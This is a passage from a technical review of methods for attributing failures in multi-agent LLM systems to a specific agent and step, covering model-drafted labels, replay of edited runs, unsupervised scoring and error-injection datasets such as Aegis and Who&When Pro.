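Huang and colleagues then used replay to see what difference the errors made. For seven combinations of system and benchmark, they selected 50 successful and 50 failed runs and restarted each from the point of an error, both with the original step and with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In failed runs of MetaGPT, a software-development team, on multiple-choice questions, the success rate was 1% with the original step and 47% with the correction. For Magentic-One on GAIA, the corresponding rates were 2.7% and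 7.6%, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

The MetaGPT result seems to conflict with the definition of an implicit failure. Correcting an error made almost half of the failed runs succeed, which suggests that many of those errors were decisive. But some corrections may have given away the answer, which is easy to do on a multiple-choice question when a stronger model writes the correction. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

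When Huang and colleagues restarted Magentic-One runs that had originally succeeded, with the original step unchanged, only 37% of the continuations succeeded again. Changes to websites could account for some of the failures, but luck probably played a large part in the original successes. The same error can therefore occur in both successful and failed runs, and a dataset made only of failed runs will miss it in the successful ones.

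## Labelling real failures with less human work

A dataset that filled these gaps would need many more labelled runs, and reading by experts already takes most of the effort. One way to reduce that reading is to have a language model draft each label for a person to check. Another is to change the suspected step, restart the system from that point and see whether it succeeds. Both methods use failures that occurred naturally, so the errors stay as varied and awkward as the ones developers meet.

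### Models draft, people check

For TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues gave the three drafting models the same information as the annotators, including the full task specification and the details of each failure. These models were also among the judges tested later, but in that test they saw only the run and the fact that it had failed.

| Model | Customer service: draft matched label | Customer service: judge alone | Programming: draft matched label | Programming: judge alone |
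|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 52.5% | 31.4% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 45.3% | 48.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 41.5% | 55.8% | 10.5% |

On the 86 programming runs, GPT-5.4 matched 48 labels as a drafter and only nine as a judge. Knowing which tests failed probably explains much of the drafter's advantage, since failed tests show where to start looking. But the drafts may also have influenced the labels they were compared with, and the table doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

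In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao and colleagues had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, draft a structured annotation of each run with supporting evidence. Two people then independently reviewed the complete run, checked the evidence and decided every label. Cohen's kappa between the two people ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. They considered purely manual annotation prohibitively expensive for 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps. Their method still required two people to go through each of the 1,184 failed runs, so the drafts could save them searching and writing but not much reading.

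### Anchoring and shared mistakes

An annotator who anchors on a draft label may check too little. If the draft for the headcount run attributes the failure to the searcher at step 2, the annotator can confirm that the searcher reported a false year and move on without checking whether the orchestrator should have mentioned the year at step 0.

The effect on agreement can be considerable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two annotators working alone choose the same step 40% of the time, and that each would match the draft equally often. Now let each of them simply accept the draft in half of the runs, independently of the other. Both accept it in 25% of runs and agree. One accepts it and the other works alone in 50% of runs, and they agree in 40% of those. Both work alone in the remaining 25%, again with 40% agreement:

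0.25 + 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55

Agreement rises from 40% to 55% even though neither annotator has become better at finding errors. The high kappas for TrajErrBench's customer-service runs and *Failure as a Process* may be partly due to this effect, because the annotators in each project worked from the same drafts. A researcher could measure the effect by hiding the drafts from some annotators at random and comparing their labels with everyone else's.

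Drafts from several models give annotators a choice, but the models may all make the same mistake. If the log of the headcount run did not include the article's text, all three models might accept the searcher's claim that the figure was for 2023 and look for the error elsewhere. Their agreement would look like strong evidence to an annotator, even though none of them had seen the date.

Any influence the drafts had on the annotators could also have favoured the three models that wrote them when Qi and colleagues tested those models as judges, but the advantage doesn't seem to have been large or consistent. With a plain prompt on the customer-service runs, GPT-5.4 came last of the seven models tested, behind all four that had written no drafts. On the programming runs, Qwen3-235B, which had also written none, tied for first with Gemini and Opus. Gemini came first on customer service, but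 it also had the best average of the seven across all the datasets, most of which it had no part in labelling.

The overlap can be less obvious when the drafter and the judge are different models from one developer. Zhao and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could read the first part of a run and predict whether the run had already passed the point of lock-in. They describe Sonnet as an independent model, and it was not shown how the runs ended. But Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted the lock-in labels. If both models make the same mistake about what an agent can recover from, and the annotators don't correct the draft, Sonnet's wrong prediction is scored as correct.

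For LongRCA Bench, Zhang, Feng and colleagues avoided the most direct form of anchoring, because the summaries they gave students contained no verdict to accept. The summaries could still influence what students read, since a student is less likely to open a stretch of the log that a summary describes as routine. Requiring students to cite original evidence catches false statements in a summary better than omissions. The summaries came from a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was also the main model in the tests of judges, and RCTA first has its model summarise segments of the log. Both the students and the judge could therefore miss an event that this model tends to leave out. However, the shared model can hardly explain RCTA's lead, since RCTA also had the highest step accuracy with four other models.

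### Comparing the model with people who have not seen its answers

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which compares the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context, reports the most encouraging blind test. GPT-5.6 Luna sorted 6,864 runs into six overlapping error categories, such as calling a tool wrongly or failing to verify the work. It had to cite at least two observations from each run, and automatic checks validated the quoted text. Two people then labelled 100 randomly chosen runs without seeing Luna's labels. The two agreed with each other on the exact set of categories in 97% of these runs, and Luna matched one of them in 98% and the other in 97%.

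Chance explains little of the 97% agreement. Luna's final labels show no confirmed error in over half of the runs, so two annotators would often both find no errors by chance. But even if chance agreement were 40%, kappa would be 0.95. With 100 runs, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is about 92% to 99%.

However, the result is about categories, and two people who both record a verification error may have different steps in mind. The strict evidence requirement also left 1,467 of the 6,864 runs (21%) unclassified, and excluding doubtful runs probably makes it easier to agree on the rest.

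Luna was also one of the ten models whose runs it labelled. In the main sample of general tasks, Yao and colleagues' figures imply confirmed errors in about 42% of Luna's own runs. The rates for the ten models ranged from 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60% for Gemma 4. Luna therefore did not obviously overlook its own mistakes, although these rates would not reveal a kind of error that all the models fail to notice.

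A similar test on a multi-agent system had much worse results. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) collected 225 runs of agents that handle industrial maintenance. A model first judged whether each run contained a hallucination, defined as a claim or action that conflicts with the evidence, the task or the agent's role. Human reviewers then judged the runs without seeing the model's verdicts. Kappa between the model and the reviewers was only 0.456, and the published counts imply that they agreed on 79% of the runs. The model flagged 36 runs that the reviewers had cleared and missed 12 that they had flagged.

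This was a yes-or-no question about a whole run, which ought to be easier than naming a step. The two studies used different models, systems and definitions, so the reason for the gap is unclear. But a model's success with one set of labels evidently doesn't reliably predict its success with another, so each project needs its own blind check. Checking 100 runs is feasible. At half an hour per reading, two people who each read every run would need 100 hours in total, whereas one person would need over 3,400 hours to read all 6,864 runs in *Harness-Bench*.

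Agreement between two models is a poor substitute for agreement with a person. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a labelling tool in which a model reads ten sample runs, suggests questions for the annotator to ask about each step, and then answers them itself. Two models agreed on 91% of their answers (kappa 0.82), but there were only 22 answers, from six runs, and the comparison does not show how often either model would agree with a person. For dataset builders, a more useful feature is the tool's record of whether a person or a model gave each answer, which would let later users tell which labels a person had made. The tool also never lets a suggestion overwrite a human decision.

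### How well models find the step unaided

The quality of a draft depends on how well a model can find errors. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that the original 2025 results on Who&When were below 15% step accuracy. In 2026, Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods on the same runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored between 30.4% and 36.4%. On LongRCA Bench, the same methods and model scored between 2.8% and 13.2%, while RCTA scored 24.1%.

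The drop is partly due to the larger number of steps to choose from. A random guess would be right about 14% of the time on Who&When, with its short and long runs combined, but only roughly 1% of the time on LongRCA Bench. The tasks and teams differ too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Within LongRCA Bench, all six methods did best on the shortest fifth or so of the runs, but their accuracy did not fall steadily after that. RCTA's accuracy rose from 18.6% on the second-longest group of runs to 23.6% on the longest.

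Zhang, Feng and colleagues also compared five models on LongRCA-Mini, the balanced subset of 200 runs. The table gives step accuracy for a plain prompt with the whole log, ECHO and RCTA. ECHO organises the log into levels of detail and has several analysts vote.

| Model | Whole log in one prompt | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 13.0% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 18.0% | 28.0% |
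| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 20.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.5% | 10.0% | 13.5% |

Among the four stronger models, the method mattered more than the model. Moving from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.6 Sol added 9.5 points with the plain prompt but only three with RCTA. Kimi K3's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is three runs out of 200, too few to show which is better. The comparison also does not hold cost constant, since RCTA makes several passes over each log and the plain prompt makes one. Stronger models released since then may well do better than any of these.

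Accuracy this low limits what drafting can save. Suppose a full reading takes *R* minutes, checking a draft takes *c* minutes, and a proportion *p* of the drafts are right. If the annotator has to read the run from scratch whenever the draft is wrong, the average time per run is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *R*

Drafting saves time only if *c* is less than *p* × *R*. If *R* is the students' typical 35 minutes and we assume a check takes ten, using Kimi K3's 31.5% for *p* gives an average of 34 minutes per run, which saves about a minute. If the drafts were right 77% of the time, as often as Gemini's matched the final labels on the customer-service runs, the average would fall to 18 minutes.

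Even ten minutes may be too low an estimate, because the annotator still has to rule out an earlier decisive error. A wrong draft may still help if it points to a later consequence of the error that the annotator can trace back. Drafting looks most worthwhile where the benchmark's output shows the model exactly what failed, and much less worthwhile for long runs where the model has only the log.

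### Editing a run and starting it again

Replay gets its evidence from the system's behaviour. Ma and colleagues call their method DoVer, short for "do, then verify", and it has four stages:

1. A model splits the failed run into attempts. Each attempt begins when the orchestrator makes or revises its plan and lasts until the next revision.
2. For each attempt, a model names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
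3. A model turns that suspicion into an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to one of its instructions to another agent.
4. The system goes back to its saved state at that step, receives the edited message and continues. Everything before the edit stays the same.

In the headcount run, one might suspect that the searcher used an article from the wrong year. DoVer could change the orchestrator's instruction to "find the 2023 headcount and give the date of the source", then let the run continue.

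Ma and colleagues tested this on Magentic-One, with GPT-4o running the agents and proposing the edits. They reran each edited attempt three times and considered the suspicion confirmed if at least two reruns succeeded. Otherwise, they checked whether the agents had followed the edit and how many intermediate milestones (up to five per task) they had reached. If the agents followed the edit in at least two reruns and gained more than 20% of the milestones, the suspicion was partly confirmed. If they followed it but made no such progress, the suspicion was refuted. All other cases were inconclusive.

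| Tasks | Edited attempts | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other easy GAIA questions | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The paper sometimes describes these results as recovering 18% to 28% of failures, but the percentages are shares of reruns. Each failed run had 2.5 to 4 edited attempts on average, so the share of failed runs with at least one successful repair could be very different. The claim that DoVer confirms or refutes 30% to 60% of suspicions matches the table if we leave out the partly confirmed ones.

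Some of the successes would probably have happened without any edit. Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When logs, so they first ran the 57 tasks again from the beginning. All of the original runs had failed, but five of the new ones (about 9%) succeeded. That is half the success rate after DoVer's edits. The baseline is rough, because the edits were tried on the tasks that failed a second time, and the runs with edits started partway through. In the more direct comparison in *MASIF*, only 2.7% of restarts that kept the original step succeeded.

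Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods in which a model criticises the final answer, and neither method rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. This suggests that it helps to intervene at the point of the error, before the agents have moved far from a workable plan. The comparison does not show how much of DoVer's success comes from the content of the edit and how much from trying again.

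DoVer did better with a different multi-agent system on school-style maths problems, where 49% of reruns succeeded. These tasks don't depend on websites and had fewer attempts per run.

### What a successful repair proves

If a run repeatedly succeeds with a corrected step and fails with the original, that is good evidence that the step made a difference, but not that it was the only cause or the earliest. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failed task. A researcher who repaired the headcount run at step 3 would still not know whether correcting step 0 or step 2 would also have repaired it.

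An edit can also make a run succeed by avoiding the mistake instead of correcting it. A new plan might send the searcher to the company's annual report, where the right figure is easy to find, without changing how the searcher reads news articles. DoVer's edits are especially hard to turn into labels because they change only the orchestrator's messages. A clearer instruction can compensate for a searcher's mistake, so the agent whose message was edited may not be the agent that made the mistake.

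Failed repairs are also ambiguous, because they don't always rule out the suspected error. In one DoVer test, the suspected error was that the browsing agent had not found a data file. The agent had already opened the file, so telling it to do so changed nothing, and the suspicion was correctly refuted. But if a run has two errors that must both be fixed, testing them one at a time will wrongly clear both.

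Many results were inconclusive because the agents could not carry out the edit. In one run, the browsing agent received a new instruction to scroll to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down only one page. Knowing that the tool was missing would help a developer more than any step label. Ma and colleagues then gave the agent a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved its handling of PDFs, after which DoVer could solve three runs that had been inconclusive.

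In the three-step replays by Chen and colleagues, the judge proposed up to three candidate errors and described what the agent should have produced at each one. The replay then tested whether the agents' next steps fitted this description. With GPT-4o as the judge, step accuracy on TraceElephant rose from 30.3% to 33.3% when the judge had the correct answer to the task, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it did not.

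The larger gain is about seven of the 220 runs. If replay corrected seven answers and spoiled none, the gain would probably not be due to chance, but if it corrected 12 and spoiled five, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The method is also somewhat circular, because the judge that suspects a step also writes the description of correct behaviour. An agent that follows a mistaken description would seem to confirm a mistaken suspicion.

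### What replay requires

To make a run restartable from the middle, a system must save its state at each step as well as its log. That state includes the messages each agent has seen and, for a browsing agent, its browsing history. Ma and colleagues adapted an existing debugging tool to save this state for Magentic-One and had to add checkpoints to the maths system themselves, which they say took considerable engineering effort. They did not attempt this for agents that work in parallel, where a checkpoint would have to capture several agents partway through their work.

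The agents' environment must also be restored to its earlier state. That is easy for a maths problem and manageable for a coding task in a container, but a live website may have changed or started blocking the agent. An agent that has sent an email or cancelled a booking cannot safely do so again, so the researcher needs a simulated mailbox or a copy of the database. The agents' original language model must still be available, or the rerun will test a different system. Yeh and colleagues consider it impractical in most situations to provide an environment that can restart at every step.

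Finally, each edit needs several reruns, and so does the unedited step. DoVer's three reruns per edit come to about eight to 12 partial runs for each failed run, without any control runs. That is a tiny fraction of the runs needed to test every step, but only because a model has already chosen which steps to test, and if it misses the real error, that error is never tested.

Replay therefore suits a second stage of labelling better than a first. When two annotators blame different steps and the environment is easy to restore, a researcher can test a correction to each step, with controls, and record the success rates. This would measure what the agents would have done, which annotators otherwise have to guess, but it would not settle which agent should have caught the mistake.

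### Training without step labels

Some researchers avoid the need for labelled training runs altogether. Trained judges such as AgenTracer usually learn from examples where the error is known. Yeh and colleagues instead trained a small model, OAT, on 100 successful runs. They convert each step into a list of numbers, *h*ₜ, taken from the internal activity of a language model, and OAT learns how these numbers normally change over the course of a run. In a failed run, it predicts the numbers for each step, *ĥ*ₜ, and the step's error score is the squared distance between the two:

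*e*ₜ = ‖*h*ₜ − *ĥ*ₜ‖²

Steps with high scores are suspected errors. Successful runs accumulate in ordinary use and need no annotation. OAT is also 200 to 5,000 times faster than the prompted judges it was compared with.

However, an unusual step is not necessarily a mistake. An agent may depart from the normal pattern for good reason, such as to abandon a dead end. Mistakes can also look normal, as in the headcount run, where the searcher's mistaken report confidently gives a figure and a year, like hundreds of correct reports.

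Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, start from failed runs whose faulty steps are unknown. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, so their method, SOAP, finds the main patterns across all the steps and gives a high score, *S*, to steps that fit a chosen group of these patterns poorly. The scores alone tend to pick steps that are too late, because a wrong click may look harmless while the confused attempts to recover from it stand out. SOAP therefore passes some of the suspicion backwards:

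final score of step *i* = *S*ᵢ + γ × *B*ᵢ

*B*ᵢ is a weighted average of the scores of later steps. A later step counts for more if the language model paid more attention to step *i* while processing it, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much this matters. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones. The best prompted method with the same model scored 39.7% and 21.8%. OAT scored 16.7% and 10.1%, but Yeh and colleagues designed it to flag a set of steps, so exact step accuracy is a harsh test for it.

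Both methods still need human labels. Yeh and colleagues used annotated failures to measure OAT's accuracy. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues hid the labels on 30% of each dataset, but used the labels on another 20% to choose SOAP's settings and those on the remaining 50% to test it. For the long Who&When runs, they used about 12 runs to choose γ, the group of patterns and the relevant language model layers, and 29 runs to test SOAP. One doubtful label among those 29 can move the score by more than three percentage points.

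## Creating failures with known errors

Even methods that train without step labels need some labelled failures for testing, and those labels may be wrong. To avoid this problem, a researcher can take a successful run and make it fail by injecting an error at a chosen step. The researcher then knows where the error is before anyone reads the log.

### Breaking a run that worked

The basic procedure has four steps:

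1. Run the system on a task until it succeeds, and save the run.
2. Choose a step and replace its action with a faulty one.
3. Let the agents continue from there.
4. If the final answer is now wrong, keep the run and record the chosen agent and step as the label. If the answer is still right, discard the run.

Suppose the headcount team had done its job properly and answered 4,600. A researcher could break the run at step 2.

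| Step | Agent | Successful run | Changed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Orchestrator | Asks for the 2023 headcount | Same |
| 1 | Searcher | Opens an article with the 2023 figure | Same |
| 2 | Searcher | Reports 4,600 | **Reports 4,100 (injected)** |
| 3 | Checker | Approves | Approves without opening the article |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Answers 4,600 | Answers 4,100 |

The label is "searcher, step 2". If the checker had opened the article at step 3, it would have found 4,600 and sent the searcher back. The researcher would then have discarded the run.

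An annotator of a natural failure has to imagine what a correct action would have been and what the team would have done next. When a failure is created by changing an action in a successful run, the original action is a correction that has already worked once. Restoring it turns the failure into a success, which is the Who&When formula's condition for a decisive error.

The label is still uncertain, partly because the steps before the injection may also contain mistakes. Huang and colleagues' model found at least one error in over half of the successful multi-agent runs it checked. Suppose the orchestrator had left out the year in the successful run too, and the searcher had found the right article by luck. Correcting that instruction and restarting from step 0 would produce a new report from the searcher, without the injected error, and the team would probably succeed. Taken literally,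 the formula would then give step 0 as the label. Step 2 is the more sensible label, since the team had succeeded despite the vague instruction, but choosing it relies on a convention that the steps kept from a successful run count as sound.

The bigger problem is that runs can fail by chance. When Huang and colleagues restarted successful Magentic-One runs without changing anything, only 37% succeeded again. Suppose that half of all injected errors always cause failure and the other half are harmless. At that failure rate, 63% of the runs with harmless errors would fail anyway. Out of 100 injections, the researcher would keep 50 failed runs in which the injected error was the cause and about 31 in which it was harmless, so almost 40% of the labels would be wrong. Most systems and tasks are probably more repeatable than live web browsing, but one success without the error and one failure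 with it are still weak evidence that the error caused the failure.

Replaying successful runs as a control before injecting a fault can reduce this risk. *VERSE* (2026), a study of coding agents, replays each successful run once and requires it to solve the task again, which catches runs that no longer work in a fresh environment. However, replaying an agent's recorded actions does not show what it would do if it continued on its own from the middle of the run. Testing that requires letting the agent continue several times from the chosen step, with the original action in place.

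### Four datasets

The four main datasets built this way differ in what they change and what they record:

- **Aegis.** Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, produced 9,533 failed runs from six multi-agent systems.
- **TracerTraj.** Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, built this collection of 2,476 labelled runs to train the AgenTracer judge. It combines injected errors with natural failures.
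- **CORRECT-Error.** Yu and colleagues made over 2,000 runs by copying the patterns of errors that people had labelled.
- **Who&When Pro.** Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, made 12,326 runs, including some with images and video.

| Dataset | What the label names | Kept only if the changed run failed? | What people reviewed | Human labels it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Agents and failure modes, no step | Yes | Failure modes in 100 runs | None for single runs, but it uses the MAST categories |
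| TracerTraj | One agent and one step | Yes, for injected errors | No review reported | None |
| CORRECT-Error | One agent and one step | No such rule stated | Whether a sample looked genuine | Labelled failures, used as patterns |
| Who&When Pro | One agent, one step and an error mode | Yes | 100 runs | None for the injected step |

All four depend on a way to tell success from failure, usually a reference answer. For GAIA questions, Aegis uses GPT-4o-mini to check whether an answer means the same as the reference. If this check wrongly accepts the original answer or wrongly rejects the one produced after the injection, the dataset can include a run labelled with a failure that the injection did not cause.

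### Writing the error

Aegis wraps an agent in software that intercepts its work, and a language model either changes what the agent reads before it acts or replaces what it has written. For example, the model could add a line to the searcher's prompt telling it to use the first figure it sees, or it could replace the searcher's report with a false figure. The errors follow MAST's 14 failure modes.

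Changing the input has the advantage that the agent makes the mistake in its own words, but the agent is also following its instructions. Aegis labels the targeted agent as at fault in both cases, even though a developer who saw the altered prompt would fix the prompt. If the log omits that prompt, a reader cannot tell that the mistake came from outside.

Kong and colleagues often attack several agents in the same run, and the average run contains 2.6 injected errors.

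| System | Attempts that caused failure | Agents attacked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| DyLAN | 34% | 2.9 out of 4 |
| AgentVerse | 44% | 3.0 out of 4 |
| MacNet | 51% | 3.6 out of 4 |
| Magentic-One | 55% | 1.0 out of 5 |
| LLM Debate | 77% | 1.9 out of 3 |

At these rates, a researcher needs about two attempts for every run kept, which is little effort compared with half an hour of an expert's time. The number of agents attacked is more of a concern. In MacNet, a judge that always blamed all four agents would find every guilty one and wrongly accuse an agent less than once in every two runs. The label also includes every injected error, with no test of whether each was needed to make the run fail. If one false figure was enough to ruin the answer, the other errors may have made no difference.

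For the injected part of TracerTraj, DeepSeek-R1 writes a faulty action, the system continues from there, and the first injection that causes a failure is used as the label. The paper's algorithm picks the injection steps at random, but the published prompt has the model choose the most critical step. Random choice would spread errors across a run, while a model looking for the easiest way to break a program would probably concentrate them where agents write code. The prompt's examples are small, specific changes, such as making a function ignore one of its inputs.

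Yu and colleagues try to make the errors resemble real ones by starting from failures that people have labelled. They match each successful run with the most similar labelled failure. GPT-5 then plans where a comparable error could occur in the successful run and how to adapt it. Given a second prompt, it rewrites the message in the agent's usual style. For example, if an agent in the labelled failure reported last year's sales as this year's, GPT-5 might plan for the searcher in the headcount run to report the 2022 figure.

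This makes the dataset depend on the quality and variety of the original labels. If an annotator blamed the wrong step, the pattern taken from that failure is wrong too, and a kind of error that nobody labelled cannot serve as a pattern. The planning prompt also has an odd rule that when several code-running steps occur in a row, the model must change the output of the last one. This suggests that some of the injected errors are false results from the agent that runs code, whereas a real interpreter does not misreport the result of correct code.

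Who&When Pro has the strictest control over what happens before the error. Liu and colleagues replay the successful part exactly, then inject a failure. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), the replay uses stored tool results and checks on the replayed browser. In the headcount run, the searcher would see the same article at step 1 even if the newspaper had since changed it. Kong and colleagues instead set the agents' models to temperature zero, which makes their outputs much more repeatable but doesn't prevent a website from changing.

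Exact replay makes the two runs identical up to the injected error, so no earlier difference can explain the failure. The steps after the injection can still differ by chance, and such a difference, rather than the injected error, could cause the failure.

### Checking that the run fails

A run with an injected error is useful as a labelled failure only if the error causes it to fail. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Who&When Pro keeps only injections that turn a success into a failure. Kong and colleagues apply the same test.

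Yu and colleagues describe no such filter for CORRECT-Error. Their prompt tells the model to write an error that leads to a wrong final answer, but this instruction doesn't guarantee that the error will do so. In one experiment, they separate runs where the injected error changed the final answer from runs where it did not. Runs of the second kind contain a known error but not a decisive one, so they could test whether a judge notices mistakes, but not whether it can explain a failure. Anyone using the dataset for failure attribution should separate the two kinds.

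The rest of TracerTraj comes from correcting natural failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues have DeepSeek-R1 propose a small correction to each step of a failed run, starting from the first. The model is given the correct solution but must not reveal it. After each correction, they run the system to the end, and they label the first step whose correction leads to success as the error.

This comes close to testing the Who&When formula directly, but it tries each step only once, so a harmless early slip can be blamed for the failure if the restart from that step succeeds by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores a diagnosis by whether its suggested correction works, also notes that a correction can work without fixing the earliest cause.

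The published prompt again differs from the algorithm. It contains the model's previous diagnoses and an instruction to name the mistaken step, so the model seems to make a series of guesses rather than check the steps in order from the beginning. If the pipeline works that way, the label is the first guess that led to a successful repair, and an earlier decisive error may have gone untested.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected 4,655 runs and labelled 2,476 of them. The others presumably include failures that no correction could repair and successes that no injection could break. More than half of the labelled runs (1,288) cover coding tasks, 630 cover maths and 558 cover general tasks such as GAIA. The paper does not report how many labels came from injection, so a user cannot easily tell how much of the collection depends on the weaker test.

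### What people checked

For Aegis, three experts each chose the root-cause failure mode in 100 runs from the test set, without seeing the injected labels. Fleiss' kappa among the experts was 0.85, and the average kappa between the injected label and an expert was 0.81. This is good evidence that the injected errors match their labels, so that experts recognise "skips verification", for instance, as skipped verification.

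It is less clear how Kong and colleagues compared the answers. Each expert chose one failure mode per run, but the label usually contains two or three errors. The agreement is also surprisingly high given how badly models did on the same kind of runs. OpenAI's o3 had an F1 score of only 22% when naming the failure modes. F1 combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the injected modes it found. Experts may be much better at this than o3, but their task may also have been easier than the benchmark's.

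People also reviewed 100 Who&When Pro runs, less than 1% of the total. A sample of that size can reveal a common fault in the pipeline. If 5% of the labels were wrong, 100 randomly chosen runs would almost certainly include at least one wrong label. But the sample is too small to reveal much about an error mode that makes up only a few dozen of the 12,326 runs.

One successful run can also produce many failures with much the same text, which makes a dataset look larger than it is. To deal with this, Jin and colleagues kept all runs on the same task in the same set when they divided Who&When Pro's 6,257 text runs into training and test sets. Kong and colleagues drew their test runs at random and mention no such grouping. A judge trained on their data may therefore have seen a test conversation during training, with a different error in it.

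### Do the failures look real?

Yu and colleagues gave experts an equal mix of injected and human-labelled failures and asked which were which. The experts took 47.1% of the injected runs for human-labelled ones, and recognised 42.3% of the genuine ones. Since the mix was equal, they were right in

(52.9% + 42.3%) / 2 = 47.6%

of cases, slightly worse than tossing a coin. They suspected genuine runs of being synthetic a little more often than the injected ones.

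The other figures from this test are inconsistent. The paper says there were four labellers, but reports that at least two out of five judged 94.4% of the synthetic runs genuine, and that the verdict was unanimous for 52.9%. Even if only two labellers had judged each of the other runs in that 94.4% genuine, the labellers would have called almost 70% of the synthetic runs genuine on average, far above 47.1%. Since 52.9% is exactly 100% minus 47.1%, it may instead be the share of synthetic runs that the experts identified correctly.

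The headline percentages are more plausible but not very precise. The labellers spent just over 120 hours in total. At half an hour per run, that is about 240 judgements, half of them on synthetic runs. The 95% interval around 47.1% would then run from about 38% to 56%. It would be wider if several experts read the same runs, because their judgements would not be independent.

The test suggests that the injected errors are not obviously artificial to an expert, which eases an early fear that injection produces absurd mistakes. But the collection as a whole can be unrealistic even if each error is believable. A dataset of 1,000 headcount runs in which the searcher reports the wrong year would probably pass, even if the team's real failures mostly came from vague instructions. The result also does not support the labels, because the experts did not have to say which step caused the failure.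 A model may also pick up surface cues that people miss.

Kong and colleagues compared whole collections instead. They removed timestamps, file paths and other formatting from the runs in Aegis, MAST and Who&When, and converted each run into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent the meaning of its text. They then used the silhouette score to measure how well the synthetic runs separated from the real ones. For one run, the score is

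silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other runs in its own group and *b* is the average distance to the runs in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The average was 0.11. The centre of the synthetic group was also 0.521 from one of the real collections and 0.398 from the other, while the two real collections were 0.490 apart.

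This is weaker evidence than the expert test, because an embedding of a whole run mostly reflects its subject and style. In the headcount run, changing 4,600 to 4,100 would barely change the embedding. The original successful runs would probably overlap with the real failures too, even though they contain no injected error. The comparison can rule out a collection whose text is quite unlike real logs, but it can't show that its errors are realistic. The two real collections also differ in their tasks and systems, so the distance between them is a loose standard for how close the created failures should be to either.

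### Failures that injection cannot produce

Injection starts from a successful run, so it cannot use tasks that the system never solves, which are the ones where developers most need a diagnosis. Successful runs can be scarce even for tasks that the system sometimes solves. For their training set, Jin and colleagues ran CaptainAgent 495 times on AssistantBench with three different models, and only 54 successful runs remained after filtering. An injection pipeline would have to make all its AssistantBench failures from those 54, while Jin and colleagues labelled 144 natural failures from the same 495 runs.

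Successful runs also tend to be shorter. In the same training set, which is mostly GAIA runs, successes averaged 17.2 steps and failures 25.9. A struggling agent retries, changes its plan and revisits the same pages, which makes the original mistake harder to find. An injected error can trigger the same behaviour, but the steps before it come from a run that was going well. Runs in Who&When Pro average 7.5 steps, which leaves even less room for this behaviour.

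Much of Who&When Pro also involves only one agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which uses the dataset to test failure attribution methods, counts 1,750 multi-agent, text-only runs, or 14% of the total. It leaves out the single-agent runs because judges already score near the maximum on them.

Including natural failures in a dataset can fill some of these gaps. AFTraj-2K, another collection that Jin and colleagues used for testing, has 1,114 failed runs, some with injected errors and some that failed on their own. For the natural failures, several language models propose the earliest decisive error and verify it. These runs add tasks the system could not solve, but their labels are open to the doubt that injection was supposed to avoid.

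A pipeline that injects one error per run will also never produce a failure in which errors interact, such as one where two wrong figures both have to be corrected. Aegis can, since it injects several errors, but its label would look the same if correcting either one had been enough. Telling these cases apart would require rerunning the task with different combinations of errors. Three errors have eight possible combinations, and the pipeline has already tried two of them (none and all three), so each run would need six more continuations, not counting repeats to allow for chance.

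Runs with several errors seem to be normal among natural failures, since the Magentic-One runs in AgentRx and the traces in TRAIL average more than five marked errors each. Yu and colleagues consider such runs uncommon but admit that their method struggles with them. In one example, the human label is step 4, where the browsing agent fails to find a volume in a university paper. Their method chose step 12, where the agent stays on a page of search results instead of opening the document it needs. Both are failures to search properly, and the later one is more obvious.

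Some failures have no faulty step for an injector to imitate. If one searcher overwrites another's figure in a shared file, for example, the failure comes from how the work was arranged. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes from MAST's analysis of natural failures that coordination breakdowns and system design flaws do as much harm as individual models' mistakes.

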